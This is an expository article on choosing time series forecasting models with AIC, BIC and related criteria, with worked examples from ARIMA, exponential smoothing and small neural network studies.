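In 1979, Edward Hannan and Barry Quinn proposed a criterion whose penalty grows just fast enough with the number of observations, n, to guarantee that the selected order eventually settles permanently on the true one. The penalty is 2c ln(ln n) per parameter, with c above 1. With c close to 1 and 1,000 observations, it is about 3.9 per parameter, between AIC's 2 and BIC's 6.9.

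When one of the candidate models is correct, consistency implies efficiency, so BIC is also efficient. AIC is not efficient if the candidates also include larger correct models, because it sometimes selects useless lags, which keep adding to the error.

AIC instead has the advantage when no candidate is correct. Suppose adding a lag would cut the error variance by a fraction r if its coefficient were known. Estimating the coefficient from n observations adds back about 1/n of the variance, so the lag improves forecasts if r is above 1/n. On average, the lag raises twice the log-likelihood by about nr + 1, where the 1 comes from fitting noise. This average increase exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 exactly when r is above 1/n. It exceeds BIC's penalty of ln n only when r is above (ln n − 1)/n, a threshold almost six times as high with 1,000 observations. At that sample size, a lag with r = 0.3 per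 cent would reduce the error variance by three times as much as estimating its coefficient adds, but BIC would leave it out in about 81 per cent of such series and AIC in about 37 per cent.

If the true process has a finite number of lags, this problem is temporary, because the threshold falls towards zero and every real lag eventually exceeds it. But if the true process has infinitely many lags with ever smaller effects, then at every n there can be lags worth estimating that BIC usually omits. Shibata (1980), in *Asymptotically Efficient Selection of the Order of the Model*, proved that AIC is efficient for such processes when forecasting an independent copy of the series. In 2005, *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes* extended the result to forecasts that continue the observed series. BIC is not efficient in this setting.

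*Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes a more serious failure of BIC, which more data doesn't fix. Its examples are pairs of regression models whose difference in log-likelihood stays bounded as n grows. Every criterion with a penalty that grows with n eventually chooses the smaller model, although the larger one predicts new data better.

*Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (Nguyen and Hirose, 2026) proves that BIC can find the smallest of the best approximations even when every candidate is wrong. The proof covers factor analysis, where a few hidden variables account for the correlations among many observed ones. It requires, among other conditions, that all the equally good models lead to the same best approximation. If they lead to different ones, chance differences in log-likelihood are typically of order √n, and a penalty of order ln n can't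 outweigh them. With 1,000 observations, √n is about 32 and ln n is about 7.

Simulations with moderate samples match the theory. Ding and colleagues simulated 100 series of 500 values from each of three processes and used the criteria to choose the number of lags. Efficiency here is the lowest available excess error divided by the selected model's excess error, so 1 is perfect.

| True process | AIC: efficiency | BIC: efficiency | AIC: average lags | BIC: average lags |
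|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with 3 lags | 0.78 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 3.01 |
| Autoregression with 10 lags | 0.71 | 0.55 | 6.99 | 4.02 |
| Moving average | 0.77 | 0.56 | 9.34 | 5.39 |

In the second row, AIC did better even though the true model was among the candidates, because 500 observations are too few for that model to forecast best. The differences in total forecast error are modest. With three true lags, even the best model has an excess error of only about 0.6 per cent of σ², so AIC's shortfall is around 0.2 per cent. For the moving average, BIC's squared error is about 1 per cent higher than AIC's.

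### Yang's impossibility result

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent criterion, whatever its penalty, can match AIC's worst-case performance in regression. AIC is minimax-rate optimal there, meaning that its largest expected error over all the processes under consideration shrinks as fast as any method could make it shrink. Yang also showed that averaging the models by their Bayesian probabilities doesn't achieve this rate.

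*Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (Casella and Consonni, 2009) goes through the proof for a regression with one coefficient β, which the criterion either sets to zero or estimates. The predictors and errors both have variance 1. A criterion with penalty λ keeps the coefficient if its estimate is larger than about √(λ/n). Consistency requires λ to go to infinity, because otherwise the probability of including a useless coefficient would not fall to zero. If the true β is half the threshold, the criterion drops it with a probability that approaches 1, and the resulting squared error is β² = λ/(4n). Estimating β would give an expected squared error of 1/n, so the ratio of the two errors is λ/4, which grows without limit.

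The table below gives the expected excess error in the same one-coefficient problem, calculated from the normal distribution, as a multiple of the expected excess error from always estimating β.

| True coefficient | AIC, any n | BIC, n = 100 | BIC, n = 1,000 | BIC, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Worst possible size | 1.65 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 7.7 |

BIC's worst case grows without limit, but very slowly, and it arises only under narrow conditions. Casella and Consonni note that Yang's β has to shrink at just the right rate to stay below the threshold. A β three times as large would shrink at the same rate, yet BIC would keep it with probability approaching 1. They call such sequences extreme, even pathological, and argue that comparisons of criteria should ignore them. Their argument is fairly convincing for a single coefficient, but less so for an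 autoregression whose effects die away gradually, because at any series length some of its lags may well have coefficients near the threshold.

Yang's theorem does not rule out a criterion that is efficient in both settings, because efficiency concerns one fixed process at a time, which is less demanding than a guarantee over all processes at once. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) achieves this by computing an index of whether some candidate appears to be correct, then using BIC if one does and AIC if none does. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) instead proposes a single criterion for autoregressions, in which each further lag adds a smaller penalty than the one before. In the simulations above, its efficiency was 0.93 with three true lags, 0.67 with ten and 0.76 for the moving average, slightly below the better of AIC and BIC each time.

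### The Hjort liver index

The Hjort liver index is a yearly measure of the condition of Northeast Arctic cod from 1859 to 2012, giving liver weight as a percentage of total fish weight. *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index* fits autoregressions with up to five lags to the 154 values. The table below reverses the signs of the paper's scores so that lower is better, and its −2 ln L̂ column is AIC minus 2k.

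| Lags | k | −2 ln L̂ | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 491.5 | 495.5 | 501.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 357.7 | 363.7 | **372.9** |
| 2 | 4 | 355.5 | **363.5** | 375.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 355.0 | 365.0 | 380.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 355.0 | 367.0 | 385.2 |
| 5 | 7 | 354.9 | 368.9 | 390.2 |

The first lag improves the fit by 134 points, and no reasonable penalty would exclude it. The second improves it by 2.2, just above AIC's penalty of 2 and well below BIC's, which is ln 154, or 5.04. So AIC selects two lags and BIC selects one. Later lags improve the fit by half a point at most, so both criteria exclude them.

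Neither result is strong. AIC favours two lags by 0.2 points, and a useless second lag would improve the fit by 2.2 or more in about 14 per cent of series. BIC favours one lag by 2.7 points, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 4, and a different prior could easily change that factor.

The study also applies the focused information criterion, which estimates the squared error of one particular quantity, such as the forecast for a given year. For one year ahead, models with one to four lags gave nearly the same forecast and estimated error, so the choice among them hardly matters. For ten years ahead, where including a trend mattered more, the focused criterion selected an autoregression with a linear trend, while AIC and BIC had both selected models without one.

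### Is AIC for forecasting and BIC for explanation?

AIC is the better choice for forecasting when many small effects contribute to the series and no candidate model captures them all. BIC is better when a few strong lags account for nearly all the predictable variation, as in the first row of the simulation, where it chose the better forecasting models. Textbooks and articles often recommend AIC for forecasting and BIC for explanation, which fits how the two criteria were derived, but Zhang, Yang and Ding call this advice misleading folklore in *Information criteria for model selection* (2023).

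Zhang and colleagues argue that whether AIC or BIC forecasts better depends on the sample size as much as on whether a candidate model is correct. No real series follows a finite autoregression exactly, but BIC may still forecast better if only a few effects are large enough to detect with the data available. AIC may forecast better even when a candidate is correct, if that candidate has many small coefficients. Zhang and colleagues also cite a case in which the better criterion changes as n increases, even though the process stays the same.

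The advice about explanation also has exceptions. BIC suits a researcher who wants to report only variables that a follow-up study of similar size would confirm. But in a small pilot study meant to find genes worth studying further, missing a real effect may be worse than including a false one, in which case AIC is the better choice.

A forecaster seldom knows which kind of series she has. Zhang and colleagues recommend AIC if she mainly wants to guard against the worst case, because BIC's error can be any number of times larger than AIC's but not the other way round. If she wants good accuracy on average, they suggest using an adaptive method such as the bridge criterion, or choosing between AIC and BIC by cross-validation.

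## Using the criteria on ordinary forecasting models

Most forecasters use AIC and BIC through software that chooses a model automatically. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) describes two such procedures in R's forecast package, one for ARIMA models and one for exponential smoothing. Both originally minimised AIC. They now minimise AICc by default, and the user can switch to AIC or BIC.

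### Choosing an ARIMA model

Seasonal ARIMA models, written ARIMA(p, d, q)(P, D, Q)ₘ, have a second set of orders. The capital letters count lags, differences and past errors that are m periods apart, with m = 12 for monthly data. For the logarithms of 240 monthly counts of overseas visitors to Australia, the procedure chose ARIMA(1,0,1)(0,1,2)₁₂ with a constant. This model predicts the change from the same month a year earlier, using the previous month's value of that change and several past errors, including those from 12 and 24 months before.

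The search runs as follows:

1. Decide whether to take a seasonal difference (D = 0 or 1). The 2008 version used a test of whether the seasonal pattern changes over time. Hyndman, in *auto.arima*, explains that the function now uses a measure of how strong the seasonality is.
2. Choose d with the KPSS test, which assumes that the series is stationary unless the data give strong evidence against it. If the test rejects stationarity, difference the series and test again, stopping at the first result that isn't significant.
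3. Fit four starting models with those values of d and D. For seasonal data they are (2,d,2)(1,D,1), (0,d,0)(0,D,0), (1,d,0)(1,D,0) and (0,d,1)(0,D,1). Include a constant if d + D is at most 1. Keep the model with the lowest AICc.
4. Try the neighbours of that model. Change p, q, P or Q by one, change p and q together or P and Q together, and add or drop the constant. Whenever a neighbour has a lower AICc, move to it and start again. Stop when no neighbour is better.

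By default p and q can go up to 5 and P and Q up to 2, which gives 324 combinations for each choice of differencing, before counting the constant. The stepwise search fits at most 94 of these, so it can miss the model with the lowest AICc. The procedure also rejects any model that is very close to non-stationary. It rejects any model whose fitting routine reports an error too, on the grounds that a model that is hard to fit probably suits the data poorly.

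For series with more than 150 values, or more than 12 periods a year, the function saves further time by using an approximate likelihood during the search and maximising the exact one only for the final model. These shortcuts suit a forecaster with many series, but the function's source file, *R/newarima2.R*, recommends switching both off for a single series if there is time.

The differencing is chosen with a test, and everything else with AICc, because AICc values aren't comparable between models with different differencing. R computes the likelihood of an ARIMA model from the differenced series, which has fewer observations. A seasonal difference, for example, turns 120 months of data into 108 values. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each observation contributes about 2.8 to −2 ln L̂, so losing twelve of them lowers AIC by 34, even if the forecasts are no better. The size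 and direction of this change depend on the units of the data. With a standard deviation of 10, AIC falls by 89, and with 0.1 it rises by 21.

R's basic ARIMA function can avoid this problem by treating the values before the series began as random with a very large variance. Hyndman and Khandakar report that choosing d by AIC this way tends to difference the series too often. They prefer as few differences as possible, because unnecessary ones harm forecasts and widen prediction intervals, though they note that Hendry disagrees. They choose the KPSS test for the same reason, since most alternatives assume that the series needs differencing unless the data show otherwise. The commercial package Minitab also applies the criteria only to models with the same differencing, according to Minitab's *Methods for Forecast with Best ARIMA Model*.

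### Choosing an exponential smoothing model

The exponential smoothing family is small enough to search completely. A model can have no trend or one of four kinds of trend, and its seasonal pattern can be absent, additive (December is 20 units higher) or multiplicative (December is 20 per cent higher). This gives 15 combinations. Errors can also be additive or multiplicative, which makes 30 models.

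R's ets() function considers 15 of the 30 models by default, as R-universe's *Package 'smooth'* notes. The function leaves out models with multiplicative trends and those that combine additive errors with multiplicative seasonality, which can require division by zero. If the series contains zeros or negative values, only the six fully additive models remain. The function fits every eligible model by maximum likelihood, selects the one with the lowest AICc, and uses it to compute forecasts and prediction intervals.

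The additive-error and multiplicative-error versions of a model give the same one-step-ahead point forecasts when their parameter values are the same. Comparing squared errors therefore can't distinguish them, but AIC can, because the likelihood also depends on how the spread of the errors changes with the level of the series. The choice between them affects prediction intervals, and so decisions such as how much stock to hold.

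Every exponential smoothing model needs starting values for its level and any trend or seasonal pattern. In *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, Snyder and Ord (2009) discuss arguments for and against counting these values as parameters in AIC. The choice can easily determine whether AIC selects a seasonal model for a short series. With monthly data, adding an additive seasonal pattern to simple exponential smoothing requires one new smoothing parameter and eleven free starting values. With 60 observations, the seasonal model has to reduce the SSE by 33 per cent to lower AIC if the starting values count, but by only 3.3 per cent if they don't.

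Hyndman and Khandakar count the starting values as parameters, which is reasonable because the software fits them to the data like any other parameter. But only half of AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter covers the chance improvement in fit. The other half covers the damage that errors in the estimate do to new forecasts. In simple exponential smoothing, the influence of the starting level is multiplied by 1 − α each period, so in a long series an error in it does almost no damage. By this reasoning, the penalty for the starting level should be about 1.

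Seasonal starting values, however, can have a lasting effect. In Hyndman and Khandakar's model of British car production, the parameter that updates the seasonal pattern is only 0.0001, so the starting pattern lasts through the series and into the forecasts. Those starting values behave like ordinary parameters and should receive the full penalty.

### When two scores are comparable

*Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, a post on Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, explains that the candidate models can be of quite different kinds and that their errors needn't follow a normal distribution. But the scores have to come from maximised likelihoods of the same observations, on the same scale, with the same constants.

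AIC and BIC require maximised likelihoods, so they can't be used on a model fitted by minimising percentage errors, for example. Least squares is still acceptable for an autoregression with normal errors. The models being compared must also treat the first few values in the same way, since some software computes the probability of the whole series and some computes only the probability of the later values given the first few.

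The AIC of a model of sales cannot be compared directly with that of a model of the logarithm of sales, because their likelihoods are densities in different units. To put the log model's AIC on the sales scale, the forecaster must add twice the sum of the logarithms of the original sales observations. For 100 observations of around 500 each, this adds more than 1,200 points.

The rules also explain why ARIMA and exponential smoothing scores can't be compared directly. Even simple exponential smoothing and its equivalent, ARIMA(0,1,1), have different AIC values. The ARIMA likelihood covers the n − 1 changes in the series, while the exponential smoothing likelihood covers all n values, given an estimated starting level.

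*ARIMA vs ETS*, part of an OTexts forecasting textbook, compares ARIMA and exponential smoothing models on 20 years of quarterly cement production. The best ARIMA model has an AICc of −107.3 and the best exponential smoothing model −0.6, where lower is normally better. However, the two models fit the training data almost equally well, with root mean squared errors of 0.100 and 0.102. The exponential smoothing model was more accurate on the following 25 quarters, with an error of 0.184 against 0.200.

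Most of the gap in AICc arises because Hyndman and Khandakar's formula for exponential smoothing starts from n ln(SSE) and drops all the constant terms, while the ARIMA score includes them. With 80 observations, the missing terms add up to −123.5. Restoring them brings the exponential smoothing score to about −124, lower than the ARIMA score. The comparison still isn't fair, because the exponential smoothing likelihood covers 80 observations and the ARIMA likelihood covers 76. OTexts recommends comparing the two families by their errors on data not used for fitting.

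*Shock Covariates and Continuous Memory* (Campuzano Almeida, 2026) describes the same problem in a comparison of two models of Ecuador's economic growth from 2001 to 2025. One is a seasonal ARIMA model, and the other is a Volterra model, in which the influence of past growth follows a smooth curve over many quarters. The ARIMA software included the constant n(1 + ln 2π) in its AIC, but a simple calculation from the Volterra model's residuals would leave it out. With 98 observations, the constant is 278.1.

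Campuzano Almeida therefore scored both models with one formula on the same 98 observations. The ARIMA model's AIC was 464.2, 40 points better than the Volterra model's 504.4. If the study had compared the software's ARIMA score of 452.5 with a Volterra score that left out the constant, about 226, the Volterra model would have appeared to lead by 226 points. The study counts the error variance as a parameter for the ARIMA model but apparently not for the Volterra model. This inconsistency would change the gap by only 2 points, too few to affect the ranking.

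### Forecasts more than one step ahead

The likelihood measures how well a model forecasts one step ahead, but a forecaster may need to know sales a year from now. This matters little if the model is correct, because a model that describes the next value properly also describes later ones. But when the model is wrong, small errors in how it carries one month into the next can build up over twelve months, so the best model for next month may not be the best for next year.

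A forecaster can predict h periods ahead in two ways. An iterated forecast predicts the next value, uses that prediction as data to predict the one after, and continues until it reaches the required date. A direct forecast comes from regressing each value on values at least h periods earlier, with a separate regression for each horizon. The direct method lets AIC or BIC score errors at the horizon of interest, but those errors overlap. With monthly data and h = 12, the errors for June and July share eleven months of shocks, so they are strongly correlated even if the model is correct.

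As in the derivation of TIC, correlated errors make the plain parameter count wrong. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2009), in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, replace the number of coefficients with a trace that takes the overlap into account. For a single predictor whose correlation with its own value j periods earlier is ρⱼ, their simpler version comes to approximately

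effective count = 1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/h) ρⱼ, summed over j from 1 to h − 1

At h = 1, each predictor counts as 1, as in ordinary AIC. At h = 12, a predictor with no correlation over time still counts as 1, but one with a monthly correlation of 0.9 counts as about 8, and the constant counts as 12. Overlapping errors contain much less independent information than the same number of independent errors, and a slowly changing predictor can match their drift by chance. The modified AIC and BIC replace k with the total of these counts.

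Pesaran and colleagues tested these changes in simulations with 60, 120 and 240 observations. The modified criteria often improved direct forecasts at horizons of six periods or more. The simpler version usually did better than one that estimates the correlation of the errors from the data.

They then forecast 170 monthly US economic series from 1979 to 2002, fitting each model to the previous 120 or 240 months. Among models that used only a series' own past, iterated forecasts with lags chosen by ordinary AIC had the lowest average squared error 12 and 24 months ahead, with either 120 or 240 months of data. With 240 months of data, direct forecasts were best 3 and 6 months ahead, and those using the modified AIC did particularly well. With 120 months, BIC was best 1 and 3 months ahead. For most pairs of methods, the difference was statistically significant in only about 15 to 20 per cent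 of the series, so the choice of method often mattered little.

A criterion for one-step forecasts did best at the longest horizons, where direct regressions are most disadvantaged by discarded observations and larger estimation errors. Pesaran and colleagues found that direct forecasts have the advantage mainly when the model leaves out important dynamics and there are enough data to estimate the direct regression well.

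Another option is to fit the model to longer horizons. R's exponential smoothing functions can minimise the average squared error over the first several steps, up to 30, according to R Documentation. These parameters no longer maximise the likelihood, so AIC is no longer justified. A similar mismatch arises when a forecaster selects a model using a normal likelihood and then judges it by absolute or percentage error. The model forecasts the mean of the next value, but the median minimises absolute error.

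### Akaike weights

When several models have nearly equal scores, a forecaster can average their forecasts instead of choosing one. Akaike weights are a common way to do this. Let Δᵢ be the AIC of model i minus the lowest AIC among the candidates. The weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

Since AIC is on the scale of −2 ln L, multiplying the difference between two models' AICs by −1/2 and taking the exponential gives the ratio of their likelihoods, adjusted for the number of parameters. A model whose AIC is 2 points higher than the best model's gets 37 per cent of the best model's weight, and one whose AIC is 10 points higher gets less than 1 per cent.

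For the four autoregressions in the earlier worked example, the weights are:

| Model | Weight from AIC | Weight from AICc |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AR(2) | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| AR(3) | 0.446 | 0.468 |
| AR(4) | 0.462 | 0.425 |

AIC selected four lags and AICc three, but the two sets of weights are almost the same, so the averaged forecast would barely change. This stability is the main advantage of averaging. Akaike weights aren't the probabilities that the models are true. To approximate those, a forecaster would have to use BIC in the same formula and accept its assumptions. The AIC values must also be comparable, so a forecaster can't use Akaike weights to average an ARIMA forecast with an exponential smoothing forecast.

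Stephan Kolassa tested the weights in 2011 on exponential smoothing models for series from the first and third M competitions. The weighted averages were more accurate and had better prediction intervals than the single model with the best score. The weighted averages did not consistently beat simpler combinations that ignore the scores.

### How well the criteria choose

Automatic selection by AIC has worked well for exponential smoothing. In 2002, Hyndman and colleagues tested it on the 1,001 series of the first M competition and the 3,003 series of the third. It did particularly well up to about six periods ahead, and at these short horizons it beat every method entered in the competitions on seasonal series. It also beat ARIMA models on the seasonal series of the third competition, while ARIMA did better on the annual ones. Hyndman suspected that having many more candidate models put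 ARIMA at a disadvantage. This is plausible, because AIC is more likely to select a model that fits well by chance when there are more candidates.

Snyder and Ord report that AIC works slightly better on average than holding back the end of the series and testing on it when choosing among the common exponential smoothing methods. Theory would suggest a small difference. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, cite a proof that holding back a fixed share of the data leads to choices comparable to AIC's in long series.

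In *Does BIC Estimate and Forecast Better than AIC?*, Medel and Salgado (2012) compared the two criteria on 1,000 simulated series. The true process had six lags with small coefficients, from 0.09 down to 0.04, and the candidate models had up to 24 lags. Each series provided one forecast error at each sample size.

| n | Median lags, AIC | Median lags, BIC | AIC's mean squared error minus BIC's | One-sided p-value |
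|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 12 | 6 | 0.08 | below 0.01 |

Medel and Salgado conclude that BIC forecasts better only in long series. The first row mainly shows the effect of having too few observations per parameter. With 50 observations, both criteria typically chose about three times the true number of lags, which AICc is designed to prevent. At this sample size, AICc's penalty for a model with 19 lags would be about 75, compared with 42 for AIC.

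The result for 5,000 observations is hard to explain. AIC chose about eight more lags than BIC on average, which should add less than 0.2 per cent to the squared error. Choosing the lags that happen to fit best could raise this figure, but hardly to the 9 per cent or so that the paper's averages imply. The result is therefore weak evidence for preferring BIC in long series, although theory favours BIC there when the true process has only a few lags.

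In *Forecast Selection and Representativeness*, Petropoulos and Siemsen (2022) compared AICc with cross-validation and a new criterion, representativeness, which favours the model whose forecasts look most like the recent history of the series. They simulated series of 20 or 80 observations with a trend, a seasonal pattern, both or neither, and added noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 50. For each combination, they generated 1,000 series and counted how often each criterion chose the correct one of two exponential smoothing models.

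When a trend or seasonal pattern was present but the noise was strong, AICc detected it less often than the other two criteria did, especially with 20 observations. When there was no pattern, AICc did best, because the other two more often selected a seasonal model with a trend. Petropoulos and Siemsen expect smaller differences on real series, whose patterns are less regular.

They also calculated when AICc should detect a seasonal pattern that raises every second value by 10. With 20 observations, AICc detects the pattern on average if the noise has a standard deviation below about 14. With 80 observations, the limit is about 31. The calculation leaves out the improvement in fit from estimating the pattern, so it makes AICc look stricter than it is.

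Counting how often a criterion picks the correct model is also an imperfect test, because a smaller, wrong model can forecast better. Costantini and Kunst simulated processes with one lag and one past error, then fitted both the correct model and an AR(1), which omits the past error, to 50 or 100 observations. The AR(1) forecast better for a sizable range of these processes.

Campuzano Almeida's study shows that results from a single series can be inconclusive. Adding the oil price and an index of pandemic restrictions reduced the ARIMA model's AIC from 464 to 403 and improved its forecasts at every horizon from one to four quarters in tests within the sample period. The Volterra model without these variables had an AIC about 100 points higher than this ARIMA model, but its average absolute error over the three quarters published after the sample ended was 0.8 percentage points, compared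 with 3.3 for the ARIMA model. Three forecast errors are too few to overturn either the AIC result or the tests within the sample period.

### Why the criteria suit thousands of short series

Business and economic series are often too short to test a model reliably on later data. Petropoulos and Siemsen assembled 103,830 real series, of which 23,826 were yearly, and half of the yearly series had 29 or fewer values for fitting. Because series are often this short, Hyndman and Khandakar usually prefer a penalised score to testing on withheld data.

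AICc is also faster than repeated testing on later data, because it requires fitting each candidate once instead of refitting it at every test date. Hyndman and Khandakar's exponential smoothing procedure took no more than a few seconds per series on an ordinary computer in 2008, and nobody had to inspect the results. A firm with thousands of series doesn't need the criterion to be right every time, because many wrong choices are between models with nearly equal forecasts, and the firm cares about the average error over all its products.

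Forecasters with a large collection of series can also adjust the penalty. In 2005, Baki Billah, Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed a criterion that uses errors on withheld data from many similar series to decide how heavily to penalise each model. On the series of the third M competition, it chose better forecasting models than AIC or BIC, particularly for longer horizons.

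## What happened when forecasters scored small neural networks

In the 1990s forecasters began applying AIC and BIC to neural networks, most of which then had fewer than a hundred weights. The calculation looked the same as for an autoregression, with the weights as the parameters. But AIC in particular could lead forecasters to choose very poor models, and even the maximised likelihood was hard to determine.

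### The airline passenger series

Faraway and Chatfield (1998), in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, forecast the monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, a well-known series with an upward trend and seasonal swings that grow as the level rises. They fitted each model to the first 132 months and forecast the last 12. Every network had one hidden layer. They trained each network from at least 50 random sets of starting weights and kept the best fit. For comparison, they fitted ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)₁₂, which has two parameters besides the error variance, to the logarithms of the data.

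The table below shows seven of their models, all scored on the same 119 observations. Bold marks the lowest score among the networks. The last two columns are sums of squared errors over the 12 test months, in units of 100,000 passengers. The multi-step forecasts all use actual figures only up to the end of month 132, while each one-step forecast uses actual figures up to the month before. The AICc values come from applying the paper's formula to its rounded AIC values.

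| Model | k | SSE | AIC | AICc | BIC | Multi-step error | One-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, lags 1–13, 4 hidden nodes | 61 | 0.26 | **−605** | −465 | −375 | 4.12 | 1.12 |
| Network, lags 1–13, 2 hidden nodes | 31 | 0.73 | −545 | −520 | −428 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| Network, lags 1, 12, 13, 4 hidden nodes | 21 | 0.84 | −547 | −536 | −467 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Network, lags 1, 12, 13, 2 hidden nodes | 11 | 1.03 | −543 | **−540** | −501 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
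| Network, lags 1, 12, 13, 1 hidden node | 6 | 1.18 | −537 | −536 | **−514** | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Linear regression, lags 1, 12, 13 | 4 | 1.18 | −541 | −540 | −526 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| ARIMA | 2 | 1.08 | −556 | −556 | −546 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

(Here k leaves out the error variance, which doesn't affect AIC or BIC comparisons. The BIC column has a penalty of k + k ln n, slightly heavier than the usual one. Faraway and Chatfield report that the usual penalty would select the same models.)

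AIC selects the network with 61 weights, which has a typical error of under 5,000 passengers a month on the training data but about 59,000 over the following year. BIC selects the network with 6 weights, which has a typical error of about 10,000 on the training data and 17,000 over the following year. AICc selects the network with 11 weights, which forecasts as well as the one BIC selects.

AIC wrongly ranked the largest network first because that network has only about two observations per weight, far too few for the approximation behind the 2k penalty. The penalty is 122 for this network, and the small-sample correction adds another 139, which moves it from first place to last. The correction is exact only for linear regression, so it is a rough guide for neural networks.

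BIC's derivation also needs many observations per parameter, so BIC is no better justified here than AIC. It chose a sensible network because its penalty is larger, at 5.8 points per weight in this version. But if the 61-weight network had reached an SSE of 0.08 instead of 0.26, BIC would have selected it too.

Faraway and Chatfield plotted the forecasts of some of their networks and found them almost linear in the inputs wherever there were data. A linear regression on three lags has a better BIC than any of the networks, and its forecasts are about as good. The ARIMA model's BIC is better still. A forecaster who followed BIC would therefore not have used a network, even though the 61-weight network's AIC is 49 points better than the ARIMA model's.

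Twelve forecast errors from a single year are too few to distinguish a multi-step error of 0.33 from one of 0.39. When Faraway and Chatfield repeated the comparison with 126 months for fitting and 18 for testing, BIC again ranked the ARIMA model first and the 6-weight network best among the networks, but the network's multi-step error was 2.59 and the ARIMA model's was 0.61. AIC again favoured larger networks, with 21 and 25 weights, whose errors were about 5.

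Both criteria did rank some bad models poorly. A network that used only the last four months of data, and so nothing from a year earlier, had by far the worst AIC and the second-worst BIC in the first exercise, and its multi-step error was 58.5.

Even the value of k was debatable. In one variant, Faraway and Chatfield took logarithms, subtracted a linear trend and the average for each calendar month, and fitted a 13-weight network to what remained. With k = 13, its BIC was −550, better than the ARIMA model's. But the trend and monthly averages are 14 more numbers estimated from the same data, and with k = 27 the BIC is −468. The network's multi-step error was 0.66, which supports the larger count, but they could not give a general rule for counting such steps.

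### Seven fits of the same network

AIC and BIC are both calculated from the maximised likelihood, so the modeller has to find the maximum. For an autoregression, least squares finds it in one calculation. A network's training error can have many local minima, where no small change to the weights improves the fit but a very different set of weights might. Training stops at whichever minimum it reaches first, which depends on the starting weights.

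Faraway and Chatfield found seven local minima for a network with lags 1 and 12, two hidden nodes and only nine weights. The SSE ranged from 2.30 to 2.51. With 120 observations, that difference changes AIC by 10.5 points, about the penalty for five weights. Two forecasters could fit the same network to the same data and get scores that far apart because they started from different random weights. The fitted weights also differed greatly between two minima that fitted almost equally well, a sign that the data did not determine them.

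The usual remedy is to restart many times and keep the best fit, but this doesn't guarantee finding the global minimum. In the exercise with 126 months, the network with lags 1, 12 and 13 and two hidden nodes had an SSE of 0.90. Adding lag 2 gives a network with 13 weights that can reproduce the smaller one exactly if the new weights are zero. Its lowest SSE therefore can't be above 0.90, but the best fit that Faraway and Chatfield found in at least 50 restarts had an SSE of 0.91, so it wasn't the global minimum.

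The minimum with the lowest SSE did not give the best forecasts either. Its multi-step error was 0.35, compared with 0.33 for the fifth-best fit. That difference is negligible, but it means that an AIC advantage of 9 or 10 points did not improve the forecasts.

### Building a network one node at a time

Forecasters can also use BIC as they build a network, so that they never have to fit a large one. Swanson and White (1995), in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, did this for nine quarterly US series, including real gross national product (GNP), unemployment, a corporate bond yield and net exports. They allowed up to five hidden nodes, but fitting all five at once would typically have required more weights than observations. They expected such a network to fit the past almost perfectly and forecast disastrously.

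The forecasters began with a linear regression and added predictors one at a time until BIC stopped improving. They then fixed those coefficients and added a hidden node, choosing its inputs in the same way. They kept adding nodes until BIC got worse or the network had five. They repeated the procedure for each of 45 quarters between 1982 and 1993, using a moving window of at most 76 quarters, and forecast one quarter and one year ahead. To imitate real forecasting, they used the figures as first published, before revisions.

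The BIC procedure seldom added hidden nodes. When forecasting one quarter ahead, it chose only linear models for six of the nine series. The table compares the full procedure with a version that stopped at the linear stage, for the five cases in which the full procedure used hidden nodes most often. The last column is calculated from the errors Swanson and White report.

| Series | Horizon | Forecasts that used hidden nodes | Effect on mean squared error |
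|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | one quarter | 9% | +45% |
| Consumption | one quarter | 7% | +3% |
| Bond yield | one year | 47% | −5% |
| Net exports | one year | 62% | −11% |
| Unemployment | one year | 22% | +9% |

Every hidden node had lowered BIC, but the nodes made the forecasts worse as often as they made them better. For real GNP, they changed only about four of the 45 forecasts, but made those bad enough to raise the average squared error by almost half. For the bond yield, the hidden nodes helped slightly, but predicting no change would have been much more accurate than the model with or without them. The networks had the lowest squared error of all the methods only for net exports.

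Swanson and White concluded that BIC was not a reliable shortcut to testing forecasts on later data. Their results are stronger evidence against adding hidden nodes than against BIC in general, since the linear models that BIC selected had the lowest squared error for several series one quarter ahead. Their procedure also violated BIC's assumptions. They fixed the linear coefficients before adding nodes, so the final weights didn't jointly maximise the likelihood. They also tried many combinations of inputs for each node, which made it more likely that a chance pattern would lower the score. BIC's penalty doesn't adjust for this search because it counts only the weights in the final model.

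### Financial series

In *An investigation of model selection criteria for neural network time series forecasting*, Qi and Zhang (2001) tested AIC, BIC and several extensions on networks that forecast the S&P 500 share index, an exchange rate and an interest rate. They report that none of the criteria was a reliable guide to accuracy on new data, and they saw no apparent connection between how well a network fitted past data and how well it forecast.

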